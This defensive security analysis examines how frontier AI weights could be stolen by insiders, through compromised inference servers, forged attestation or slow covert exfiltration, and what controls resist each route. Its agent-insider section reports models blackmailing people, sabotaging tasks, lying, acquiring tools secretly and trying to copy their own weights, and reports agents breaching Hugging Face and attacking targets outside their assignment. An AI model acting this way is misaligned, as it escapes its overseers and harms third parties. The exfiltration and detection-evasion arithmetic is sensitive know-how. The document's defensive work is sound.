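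The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage verdicts in August because the evidence was too weak to prove that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervision. The judge refused his lawyers' request for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

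The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). At trial, his lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. In October, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms. One of them, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denies ever investing in Zhisuan (The Straits Times, *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*).

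As the verdict stands, Ding stole for his own business, and the courts have not found that a state recruited him. In late 2023 he applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China match the world's best computing infrastructure. But he had finished taking the files by then, and the judge's ruling concerned what he knew and intended while taking them. A government can still gain from a thief it did not recruit if the thief later seeks its support.

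RAND's SL3 benchmark relies partly on deterrence. Companies are supposed to tell staff that they monitor access to the weights, and to warn them of severe consequences. Ding's sentence of less than a year seems mild given the value of what he took, though the theft also ended his career and he may be deported from the United States. Those losses would matter less to someone a foreign state had recruited with the promise of a new life.

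### Spies who went unnoticed for longer

RAND's other case from a technology company is that of Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola software engineer accused of sending confidential material to China. In 2012 a court sentenced her to four years in prison for stealing trade secrets, several times Ding's term. RAND lists her as an example of candidate placement, but the facts it reports would fit an ordinary thief equally well and do not establish that a government trained her or placed her in the job. The Huawei case is also an accusation, and it concerns a company's business dealings rather than the recruitment of an employee.

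The clearer examples of states recruiting insiders come from government agencies. Cuba recruited Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, because she opposed American policy towards Central America. She spied for well over a decade and had access to the identities of American covert agents. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, gave counterintelligence secrets to a foreign power and escaped detection for even longer. He said he did it only for the money, though people who knew him suspected other motives. In 2023 American authorities arrested two Navy sailors and accused them of passing military information to China for bribes.

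None of these people took model weights either, and a model is not worth stealing in small pieces, as documents are. The cases are better evidence of how long a recruit can go undetected. Montes and Hanssen worked for agencies experienced in protecting secrets, which still took many years to find them. A recruit inside an AI company could do nothing suspicious for just as long, then act once, when a particularly valuable model appeared.

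### How many people may touch the weights

RAND's experts disagreed on whether a company should limit access to the low tens of people. The answer depends partly on how fast the risk grows with each extra person.

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose that in any year each person with access has a 0.1% chance of becoming somebody's recruit, and that what happens to one person has no bearing on the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people is a recruit by the end of the year is

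1 − 0.999ⁿ

If the company's rules mean that one person cannot copy the weights alone, the thief needs two recruits. The chance of having at least two is 1 minus the chance of having none and the chance of having exactly one:

1 − 0.999ⁿ − *n* × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹

| People with access | At least one recruit in a year | At least two recruits in a year | At least one recruit in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
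| 20 | 2% | 0.02% | 10% |
| 200 | 18% | 2% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 59% | more than 99% |

If 200 people have access, requiring two recruits for a theft instead of one lowers the yearly risk as much as cutting the group to 20 would. It helps much less with 2,000 people, who would probably include two recruits anyway. The risk also grows over time because a recruit may stay in place for years. On these numbers, a company with 200 people on its access list would have a 26% chance of acquiring at least two recruits within five years.

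Nobody knows the true yearly chance. Nevo's illustration assumes a 2% doubt about each employee, 20 times the figure used here, but he gave no time period. A bigger problem is the assumption that each person's risk is independent of the others', which fails in at least two ways.

Recruits are likely to come in groups, because an employee recruited by a state can tell it which colleagues are in debt or unhappy, recommend a friend for a job, or supervise the person who has to give the second approval. If a state with one recruit gets a second half the time, its chance of having two among 200 people is about 9% a year (the 18% chance of having at least one × 0.5), rather than the 2% expected if recruitments were independent.

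A state also chooses whom to approach. Suppose it makes ten serious attempts a year to recruit people with access to the weights, and each has a 2% chance of success. Its chance of recruiting at least one person in a year is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), whether 20 people have access or 2,000. Shortening the access list would then not reduce the risk in proportion, and may make it easier for the state to work out whom to approach.

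A short list still has advantages. A state trying to recruit an insider has fewer people to choose from, so it is less likely to find one with a weakness such as gambling debts. The company can also look after 20 people much more carefully than 2,000. RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights, and at SL5 it adds personal protection for those who handle sensitive material. It cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data out, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. Colleagues in a small team are more likely to notice such behaviour, though in most of the cases in the report nobody did.

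### Interfaces that do not hand over the file

The dispute is easier to settle once "access" means something more specific than reading the whole file. RAND's SL3 benchmark gives different limits for different kinds of access:

- Up to 100 people may run any code they like on the weights, through an interface that restricts how much data comes out.
- Up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, in a room where no electronic devices may go in or out.
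- Up to 20 may make copies.

Everyone else uses narrower interfaces. A customer or an ordinary employee sends in text and gets text back. A trusted researcher who wants to train the model further can send in data and corrections and get back the results without seeing the weights. RAND warns that the security team has to review such functions closely. A function that returns only one weight per call could still leak a trillion weights if someone called it a trillion times.

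The interface with restricted output gives researchers the most freedom outside the isolated room. RAND suggests allowing each researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, which is plenty for reading results. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to take out a one-terabyte model. RAND also advises companies to assume that the useful part of the file is at least ten times smaller than the whole, since a thief can store the numbers less precisely and may not need all of them. That reduces the time to about eight years, by which point most models would no longer be worth stealing.

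These calculations assume one malicious insider. RAND suggests a maximum of about 50 accounts with an allowance, and if all 50 worked together, they could take the reduced file in two months. They would also exceed RAND's suggested limit on total output, which is 1% of the weights' size each year. The company therefore needs a cap for the whole group as well as one for each person, and it should expect complaints when researchers reach the group's cap in a busy month.

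Some necessary actions are dangerous whatever interface staff use, so more than one person should approve them. For example, someone has to be able to copy the full weights when the company opens a new data centre. RAND recommends that several people approve each such copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, and that the number of copies be fixed in advance. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, even when the change is urgent. Sensitive actions should wait for a security review, and permissions should expire unless someone renews them.

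A recruit may not need an accomplice if the second approver is tired and signs off on a change without reading it closely. Suppose reviewers approve one malicious change in ten by mistake. With 200 people and one attempt a year, a lone recruit would then get through in about 1.8% of years, the same as the table's figure for having two recruits in place. Repeated attempts would raise the chance, unless a refusal leads to an investigation.

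RAND adds measures to catch insiders. The company can hire an outside team, give it an employee's credentials and ask it to try to steal the weights. It can also leave a fake copy of the weights on a server that nobody has a reason to visit and set an alert for anyone opening it, though RAND reports that many experts think such traps are ineffective. At SL4 the company occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and at SL5 nobody handles the stored weights without supervision.

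All of this slows work down. Popular tools for finding faults in a model, or for studying how it works inside, give the user full access to the weights, so a company that adopts RAND's interfaces has to rebuild or replace those tools. The experts who resisted small numbers had reason to worry about slower work, but the problem mainly affects a company that cuts its list of people without changing its tools. With good interfaces, a few hundred researchers can work on a model that only 20 people can copy, which ought to satisfy most of the experts on both sides.

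### Software agents with staff permissions

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running code or editing files. A company that gives an agent an employee's permissions has in effect added an insider.

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argue to the US government that misaligned AI is an insider risk. They note that, under the standard definitions, insider risk arises when someone has authorised access and uses it in a way that does damage, whether on purpose or not. Since the definitions do not require malice, nobody has to settle whether a program can have intentions before treating it as a risk.

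The US military reportedly now runs AI models on classified networks, and its staff can build agents that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. In laboratory tests, models have blackmailed people, sabotaged tasks, secretly acquired tools they were not supposed to use and lied about what they had done. Some have tried to copy their own weights elsewhere. Most of the government's insider rules define an insider as a person, so its programmes for screening and monitoring staff may not cover agents.

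The memo acknowledges that behaviour in tests designed to provoke it does not show what a model will do at work, and it cites only occasional odd behaviour outside the laboratory. A month later, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. This was stronger evidence than the tests because the agents attacked a real company that had not agreed to it, although they targeted that company's systems and not OpenAI's weights.

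For theft, at least, AI models pose a different risk from human staff, although Pistillo and colleagues call the two risks "functionally indistinguishable". An agent has no debts and no family to threaten, and a company can record everything the agent does and switch it off. But an outsider may be able to mislead an agent with a carefully written document, and a hacker who takes over an employee's account may gain control of that employee's agents too.

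The most important difference between employees and agents is that agents running on the same model share the same weaknesses. A message that persuades one agent to do something it shouldn't will probably persuade the others. A company that lets one agent write a change to sensitive code and another approve it has therefore not met the two-person rule in any useful sense. Requiring a human approver would be better, although people who approve hundreds of changes a day may not read them.

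Agents can also undermine the limits set for people. Suppose a company follows RAND and gives 100 researchers access to the weights, and each researcher runs ten agents under their own name. The access list still shows 100 people, but 1,100 users can reach the weights, including 1,000 agents that run all night. If every agent also gets its own one-gigabyte monthly allowance, the total is 11 times what the security team planned. A company can avoid this by giving each agent its own identity, with fewer permissions than its owner and a share of its owner's allowance.

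The memo recommends three measures:

1. Test agents under conditions like those of their actual job.
2. Monitor them continuously and block harmful actions.
3. Keep further controls in place in case an agent gets past the tests and the monitoring.

It also recommends that organisations decide in advance which behaviour would lead them to revoke an agent's access. A simpler precaution for weights is to have agents use the model through the same text interface as customers, since an agent does not need to read its own weights to run. The company can reserve direct access to the weights for the few tasks that require it.

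### What this means for a model in public service

Serving a model to the public does not in itself require giving more people read access to the weights. The servers load the weights and process customers' text, and on an ordinary day no employee has to look at the file. A company with good interfaces could serve hundreds of millions of people while only 20 of its staff could copy the weights.

Offering a model to the public adds people who can change the systems around its weights. Engineers update the software on the inference servers, manage the encryption keys and set up new sites. Each new site needs an authorised copy of the weights, and if a cloud company owns the site, its staff may also be able to reach the machines. The more often the developer makes copies, the more routine the approvals become and the less attention each one gets.

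Outages also put pressure on security rules. If the model stops answering at night, the engineer on duty will want to fix it at once, but a rule that requires a second approval and a security review will delay the repair. RAND says that at SL5 a company must put security ahead of keeping the service running, and must not allow an outside device on the isolated network even to fix a critical problem with the live product. A company that sells access to its model will find that hard to accept. It can reduce the conflict by paying for a second approver on every shift and preparing safe repairs in advance.

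Limits on outgoing traffic also work against insiders, if they can reach the weights only through the company's network. RAND recommends guards, searches and a ban on devices near the machines to stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. An engineer who can change the software on an inference server can do whatever a hacker in control of that server could do, until someone notices the change.

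## Compromised servers: reaching the weights while the model runs

A hacker who takes over an inference server can reach the weights without help from staff, because the server must keep them in a usable form while it handles customer requests.

### Why a running model cannot stay encrypted

A developer can encrypt the weights on disk and in transit to a server. Only someone with the key, a secret number typically 32 bytes long, can then read them. Methods exist for computing on encrypted numbers, but they are too slow for a chatbot, according to *OTRO* (2026), a paper on protecting the text that users send to AI services.

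An ordinary inference server therefore fetches the encrypted file, gets the key and writes the decrypted weights into the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia. Nvidia's recent B200 GPU has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, according to Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The server they tested had eight B200s, with a total of about 1.46 terabytes, enough for a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. An intruder on one such server could have access to a complete copy of the weights. A developer may spread a large model over several servers, and the intruder would then need access to all of them to get a complete copy.

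The weights also stay fixed while a model is in service. As Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM*, weights keep changing during training, usually on a few closely managed clusters of machines. Once the model is in service, the same weights may stay in memory through millions of requests, often on rented hardware. An intruder whose connection drops halfway can come back later and continue copying them.

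The decryption key needs protection too. RAND notes that an attacker could steal it through a side channel, such as a chip's power use, even though many experts think side channels leak information too slowly for anyone to ever extract whole weights. An attacker who already had the encrypted file, perhaps from a neglected backup, would then need nothing more from the server.

### From a user's request to the chip

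A request passes through several layers of software before it reaches the accelerator. The details vary by company, but an intruder would gain something different from each layer.

The public interface receives the customer's text, checks the account and applies limits and filters. An intruder who controls it can read conversations and use the model without restrictions. This is serious but doesn't give them the weights, though it may help them attack the machines behind the interface.

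The scheduling system decides which machines run which programs and starts more copies of the model when demand rises, so it often has access to permissions for loading the weights. An intruder who controls the scheduler could start their own program that looks like an ordinary new server. RAND reports that hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left the administration consoles of Kubernetes, a widely used scheduling system, open to the internet without a password.

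The inference software has to load and read the weights to run the model, so anyone who can make it run their own code can usually read them too. It also processes customers' text, which gives attackers a way to reach it even if the company has blocked every other route.

The hypervisor runs beneath it. Cloud companies commonly divide a physical machine, or host, into virtual machines that behave like separate computers, and the hypervisor is the program that keeps them apart. An intruder who controls it can normally read the memory of every virtual machine on the host. A hostile customer, or tenant, on the same host might gain the same access by breaking out of their own virtual machine.

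Finally, the accelerator has its own built-in software and its own driver, the program through which the rest of the machine controls it. An intruder at this level can read the weights directly and may escape the developer's monitoring, which mostly covers the layers above.

Meeting RAND's benchmarks removes some of these layers. At SL3, machines that hold weights do no other work and serve no other organisation. At SL4, requests enter through specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code and accepts only requests for an answer or, if necessary, further training. This hardware has fewer functions to attack, but the developer has to rebuild part of its service whenever it wants a new feature.

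### Flaws that researchers have published

Flaws in the software that serves models are the most direct danger. RAND's examples include ShellTorch, which let outsiders run code on TorchServe, a program for serving models. The security company Oligo found it in 2023, and TorchServe's maintainers released a fixed version. In December 2023 researchers reported a way to run code through Transformers, a popular Hugging Face library, because the library did not restrict its input enough. Four critical flaws in MLflow, which engineers use to track models, were disclosed a month later. Flaws in Ray, a system for spreading AI work over many machines, let attackers tamper with models, reach sensitive data and mine cryptocurrency at the victims' expense.

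In each of these cases, software that should only have processed someone's data carried out their commands. The same can happen through the model itself. A user of MathGPT, an application that turned questions into code and ran it, could get the application to run commands by prompting the model to write them. Nvidia's security testers found a similar problem in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. A developer that lets its model run code should therefore run that code on machines that hold no weights.

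Other flaws affect shared hardware. In January 2024 Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data another program had left in the same machine's GPU memory, which could include fragments of a model's answers or weights. It affected chips from several makers, though not Nvidia's, and the makers fixed some of them.

Jain and colleagues describe two attacks that bypass the serving software. In TunnelS, an attacker on another host uses a modified driver to read a GPU's memory while the connection between the GPU and the main processor is idle, and the victim's model keeps answering. In Hermes, a device attached to that connection records the traffic, and the attacker reconstructs the model from it. Both attacks rely on serving software storing a model in large, unbroken blocks and in a predictable order, which makes raw memory easy to interpret.

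Most of these flaws are in public tools, and a frontier developer may have heavily modified those tools or written its own. None is known to have led to the theft of a frontier model. They are better evidence of how often people make such mistakes than of any particular company's weakness. Even very carefully examined software has them. OpenSSL, which protects much of the world's internet traffic and is older and slower to change than AI software, had 21 high-severity flaws reported in nine years, or about one every five months, according to RAND.

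A published fix protects only those who install it. The breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for installing critical updates on production systems within seven days, which is demanding for thousands of servers that customers are using.

### AI and the price of a flaw

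Until recently, finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software often took skilled people months. AI is reducing the human work required. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top of its scale of dangerous abilities. In the 2025 edition of that scale, a model could reach Critical either by finding and exploiting, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. OpenAI assigned the rating itself, and it gives only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities.

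The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber filters, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of runs on a simulated network, the model completed an attack through a supplier on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests show that models are getting better at carrying out attacks with many steps, but they don't measure how quickly a model would find a new flaw in an inference server. OpenAI's agents had already broken into a real company, Hugging Face, in July.

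Defenders can use the same models, and a frontier developer has some advantages. It has the complete source code of its own system, it can search that code before putting it into service, and it can use its best model before anyone outside the company. A simple calculation shows how much this might help:

flaws open at any time = new flaws per year × years each one stays open

Suppose a developer's inference software acquires ten exploitable flaws a year and each takes six months to find and fix. On average five are open at any moment, and if they arise at random, the chance that none is open is below 1%. If AI reduces the six months to one, the average falls to 0.8 and the chance that none is open rises to about 43%. But if the company also uses AI to write twice as much code, with flaws at the same rate, that chance drops to 19%. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how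 AI could help defenders a great deal and still leave a patient attacker with a good chance of finding a way in. Companies that are slow to install fixes are likely to be worse off, because attackers can also use AI to work out from each published fix what the flaw was.

### What confidential computing encrypts

If a developer can't make the software free of flaws, it can at least reduce the amount of software that can reach the weights. Confidential computing does this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the machine that the hardware seals off from everything else. The main processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold. In the versions that matter for AI, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the sealed area is a whole virtual machine.

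Nvidia extends the boundary to its H100 and B200 GPUs. The hardware then also encrypts data and commands passing between the main processor and the GPUs, and traffic between GPUs in the protected group. A device like the one in Hermes would record only encrypted traffic.

Sources disagree about whether the weights are still encrypted once they reach the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid say they are, as does *C8s* (2026), a paper on running confidential services across many machines. Jain and colleagues say the weights are stored there unencrypted and the chip only controls who may read them. Jain and colleagues are probably right, because they cite a detailed technical study of Nvidia's design, whereas Asad and Grunseid measured speed and took the security guarantee as given. RAND also noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not protect against physical attacks. The disagreement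 matters mainly for a thief who can open the machine and probe the GPU, which is difficult because the memory is inside the same package as the processor.

### What attestation proves

A developer that sends weights to a distant machine needs to know that the machine really is running in this protected mode. Attestation is a procedure for checking this remotely. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The server starts, and its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software that it loads.
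2. The main processor signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. The GPU provides its own signed report that it is in confidential mode.
3. The developer's key service checks both signatures and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
4. If everything matches, the service sends the key that decrypts the weights.

If an administrator at the cloud company started the server with altered software, the fingerprint would be different and the key would not arrive. Someone who copied the encrypted file to another machine would not get the key either.

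However, a correct report shows only that genuine hardware started with the expected software. If that software contains a flaw like ShellTorch, the report will still be valid, and a customer who exploits the flaw will be inside the sealed area with the weights.

### Why RAND's experts agreed on it

RAND mentions only two points of overwhelming agreement about securing weights, both of which many experts raised independently. One was the need for sound basic security, and the other was confidential computing as the next step. Confidential computing is appealing because it removes the cloud's administrators, the hypervisor and the other tenants at once from the parties that can read the weights. It is also the only measure that the SL4 benchmark lists under protecting weights in transport and use.

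The experts had a particular form of it in mind. RAND sets three conditions:

- The TEE must resist physical attack.
- The key that encrypts the weights must be created inside the TEE and never leave it.
- The TEE must run only code that the developer has specified and checked beforehand, and that code must output nothing except the model's response.

The last condition may be the hardest to meet. A developer could already run its ordinary inference software in a TEE, but that software depends on large amounts of outside code, and RAND doubted that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict review. To get the full benefit, the developer has to write a much smaller program that does little besides run the model, and then keep it small. That would be hard for most companies while they compete on speed and features.

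For SL5, RAND goes further and proposes a device that keeps the weights inside a tamper-proof enclosure and has no function for releasing them. Banks and internet authorities already protect their most important keys in similar devices called hardware security modules. But keys are tiny, and a version that can hold a terabyte of weights and serve millions of people would still need to be developed.

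### What it costs and who uses it

Jain and colleagues say that most models run without confidential computing because it slows them down, and cite delays of about 10 to 20%. More recent measurements in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) are lower, with a slowdown under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. With well-configured software, the protection reduced the output of a 229-billion-parameter model by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With standard software and settings, the loss could reach 30 to 40%, mostly because of the way the software sent instructions to the GPU. Each instruction took at least 12 microseconds longer when encrypted, and a simple test program sent about 181 of them for every step of writing an answer. Sending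 them one by one made each step take 2.4 times as long, but bundling them cut the slowdown to 4%. Training was harder to speed up, with an overhead of 10 to 13%.

Both of them work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, and they tested only one server. Still, comparing identical runs on one machine is a good method, and their explanation fits the numbers. If they are right, a 3% slowdown would mean that a company with 10,000 servers needs about 310 more to do the same work. Those extra servers would be expensive, but would cost little compared with developing a frontier model.

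The technology is therefore available now, though it barely was when RAND wrote. Google Cloud offers confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Microsoft's Azure also sells confidential virtual machines. Meta, Microsoft and Google are assembling confidential services for language models, according to *OTRO*. Much of this work is meant to keep users' conversations private from whoever runs the servers. The same hardware can protect weights, but a service designed for privacy may not meet RAND's stricter conditions. Developers seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to tell whether it does.

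Nvidia's Vera Rubin system can protect a full rack of GPUs, the largest protected group so far, according to Jain and colleagues. Traffic between racks is not protected, and when a group of machines shares a model, one unprotected machine is enough to break the protection.

### Attacks on the sealed area

The best-known recent attack targets the main processor. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used second-hand parts to build a device that sits between a memory module and the motherboard and records the data passing between them. It cost under $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such equipment. The attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes it as a three-minute attack.

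With this device, the researchers extracted the secret key that an Intel processor uses for attestation, from a machine that Intel's checks rated fully trusted and up to date. They could then sign false reports. They also passed Nvidia's check with a GPU report from a different computer while running their own programs unprotected. If attackers used a method like this to steal weights, it would defeat the third step of attestation, and the developer's key service would send the key to the weights to a machine whose owner could read everything.

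Neither manufacturer plans to prevent this attack. Intel (2025) said the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors.

The attack is most damaging where strangers can offer their own machines, as in some of the blockchain services the researchers tested. A frontier developer can limit this risk by keeping a list of individual processors in data centres it knows and refusing keys to any others. A thief would then have to tamper with a machine on the list. That is a serious obstacle for a criminal, but a smaller one for a state that has recruited a technician or has legal power over the building.

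Other attacks don't require physical access to the server. In May 2026, Shen and Qin showed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that software alone could extract the secret from which AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors, known as Milan, derive their attestation keys. An intruder who controls the host, including its firmware, could forge a report claiming that the machine was running any version of AMD's security software. Confidential computing is supposed to protect against intruders who take over a cloud host. AMD had briefly acknowledged one of the underlying flaws in 2021, without technical details, and issued a new security notice when the researchers' embargo ended. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, so a developer could reasonably stop accepting reports from those processors.

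### CloakLM

For machines that lack confidential computing, or where someone might read the GPU's memory in spite of it, Jain and colleagues propose scrambling the layout of the weights in memory. They assume that the developer's virtual machine, drivers and serving software have not been compromised, and that the attacker is on another host, on a GPU that shares the same connections, or beside the machine with a recording device. This attacker sees raw data but not the map that shows which piece of memory holds which part of the model.

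CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order and scatters their contents across the GPU's memory, so an attacker needs a map of where the pieces are to reassemble the weights. It can repeat the scattering while the model runs. It also fills the connection between processor and GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone trying to copy data over it.

In a test modelled on TunnelS, the researchers copied a GPU's memory and tried to reassemble the model. With ordinary serving software, they recovered pieces of up to 11 gigabytes within about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not recover even 64-megabyte pieces in the same time. In a simulation of Hermes, they reconstructed a small image-type network perfectly without the defence, but with the layers in random order the copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to 50%, the same as guessing between its two possible answers. The team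 saw no measurable slowdown in the models' answers. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, which would add some 18 minutes for a terabyte loaded in sequence.

The added traffic slowed the copying of 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. At the same speeds, a terabyte would take nearly three hours instead of 15 minutes. The delay might give a security team time to respond to an alarm, but it wouldn't stop a thief nobody had noticed.

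CloakLM has clear limits, most of which Jain and colleagues state. It does not protect against an intruder who controls the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware, who can read the map, or who can alter the program that runs the model. A successful attack on the inference software is likely to give an intruder this kind of access. The team tested language models of 8 to 30 billion parameters against only two existing attacks, neither designed with CloakLM in mind. They did not test an attacker who knew about the scrambling and looked for patterns in the numbers themselves. They aim to make theft harder, not impossible, and their results so far support only that claim.

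### What a served model is exposed to

The defences work against different intruders, so a developer has to decide which ones it expects.

| Where the intruder is | Confidential computing | CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the inference software | No protection | No protection |
| In control of the host or hypervisor | Protects while attestation is sound | No protection |
| On a neighbouring machine or GPU | Protects within the sealed group | Makes a copy hard to reassemble |
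| Recording traffic between processor and GPU | Protects | Makes a copy hard to reassemble |
| Probing the GPU's memory by hand | Probably no protection | Makes a copy hard to reassemble |
| Recording traffic to the main memory | No protection | Not designed for this |

The first row matters most for a model that anyone can use, because customers can send text to the inference software from anywhere. Every other position requires the attacker to have already broken into something else or to be near the machine. A developer that only moves its existing software into a TEE protects its weights from the cloud company's staff but does little to protect them from its own customers. For that, it also needs the small, closely reviewed program that RAND described.

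Adding servers also increases the risk of remote theft, though not in proportion to their number, because servers running the same software have the same flaws. An attacker who can exploit one of those flaws can choose the server with the weakest monitoring. The company has to fix the flaw on every server, since a single overlooked one still holds the whole model.

It would be prudent to assume that an OC5 attacker will control some inference server at some point in a model's life. Confidential computing with a minimal program inside the protected environment could make it much harder to reach the weights from there, but it is unlikely to be enough alone while attackers can forge attestation and software still has flaws. An intruder who reaches the weights must still get a terabyte out of the building, and how hard that is depends on the network around the server.

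## Whether a terabyte can leave a data centre unnoticed

An intruder who can read the weights on an inference server still has to get them out of the data centre. The obvious route is the connection that carries answers to customers, because the developer cannot close it without shutting down the service. Sending the weights at full speed would make that connection unusually busy. The intruder could instead send them slowly, mixed into ordinary answers, but the developer would then have more days to notice.

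### How an egress limit works

Answers from many inference servers typically leave a data centre through a few gateways, machines that pass traffic between the internal network and the internet. A gateway can count the outgoing bytes and hold back anything above an hourly or daily cap. It doesn't need to understand the data, so disguising the weights won't get more of them past the cap.

The cap on outgoing data has to be higher than customers' normal traffic, and a thief can use the difference. Suppose customers receive 1,000 gigabytes (GB) a day and the cap is 1,200 GB. An intruder could send out 200 GB a day without displacing any answers to customers, and could steal a one-terabyte file in five days. The developer can close that gap by inspecting the format of outgoing traffic and blocking whatever is not an answer to a customer. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend a one-in-one-out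 rule, under which a message may leave only if it matches a request that came in. An intruder would then have to hide the weights in replies to requests from customer accounts.

An intruder who controls the servers may be able to change a limit enforced by software on the same network. That is probably why RAND's SL4 benchmark puts the limit in hardware. The benchmark also includes attempts by the company to steal its own weights, both by hand and with automated tools. Such tests are a good way to find connections that the company forgot to meter.

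### Three speeds of leak

Rinberg and colleagues sort leaks by how much time they give the defenders.

A fast leak is over within hours, before anyone has properly investigated an alarm. Only automatic measures can stop it, such as a cap on outgoing data or a gateway that cuts off a server when its traffic jumps.

If a leak takes days or weeks, the security team has time to isolate the suspect machine, freeze the accounts receiving the data and replace the keys. The paper also suggests lowering the allowance of suspicious accounts during the investigation and talking to their owners, since odd-looking text may come from a customer doing unusual but legitimate work.

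A leak that takes months or years may not be worth finishing, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. Developers also rebuild and replace servers, so an intruder may lose access partway and have to break in again. But the extra time helps defenders only if they are looking for intruders. The SolarWinds intruders had about 14 months inside their victims' networks.

Caps and checks push a leak towards the slow end of this range, and compression pushes it back.

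### The arithmetic of a leak

Brown and colleagues put these factors into a simple model. In words, it comes to:

days needed = file size ÷ (compression factor × covert data per day)

chance of escaping notice = (1 − p)^days

Here *p* is the chance that the defenders notice the leak on any given day. The covert data per day is the number of accounts the thief controls, times the data each one receives, times the share of that data that can carry hidden information. The paper writes compression as a fraction, such as 1/32, and multiplies the file size by it, which gives the same result as dividing by 32.

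If a service sends out 1,000 GB a day, a thief who could fill all of that traffic with weights would copy a one-terabyte file in one day. If checks on the service's answers left only 0.5% of the traffic usable, or 5 GB a day, the copy would take 200 days. Compressing the file 16-fold would cut that to 12.5 days.

| Leak | Days needed | Escapes notice if *p* = 0.1% | If *p* = 1% | If *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
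| All traffic usable, no compression | 1 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 0.5% usable, no compression | 200 | 82% | 13% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.5% usable, 16-fold compression | 12.5 | 99% | 88% | 53% |

With a 1% chance of detection each day, the checks alone make a near-certain theft unlikely, but compressing the weights makes it likely again.

Compression also weakens a traffic cap that works without any checks. Rinberg estimated in 2026 that a cap high enough to serve customers would give a security team about a day to catch a theft. With 16-fold compression, the team would have an hour and a half. Using all the capacity for 90 minutes would cut off every customer, which is hard to miss, but a thief who used a tenth of it would finish in 15 hours.

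The factor of 16 is measured from a file that stores each parameter in two bytes. If the terabyte is a trillion parameters at one byte each, the developer has already halved the file. The smallest version that still worked well in the experiment used 1.15 bits per parameter. For a trillion parameters that is about 144 GB, only seven times smaller than a terabyte. The leak would then take 29 days, and with a 1% chance of detection each day, the thief would escape notice 75% of the time.

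Nobody has published a measured value of *p*, the daily chance of detection. Brown and colleagues used 0.1%, assuming that a careful thief would keep it low, but they call the figure highly situational. The SolarWinds intruders lasted 14 months, which fits a low figure better than a high one. They would have had about a 1% chance of lasting that long if *p* were 1%, and about a 65% chance if it were 0.1%. This is weak evidence, because it is a single case, people remember the intrusions that lasted, and the SolarWinds intruders didn't have to move a terabyte.

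The model assumes an independent chance of discovery each day, but a company's monitoring may be able to detect a given method or may always miss it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the monitoring has a 2% chance of spotting the leak each day, and a 50% chance that it would never spot it. The average is still 1% a day, but the thief now has a 51% chance of going undetected for 200 days instead of 13%. Slowing a leak down therefore helps less than the formula suggests, unless the developer keeps changing how it monitors for leaks.

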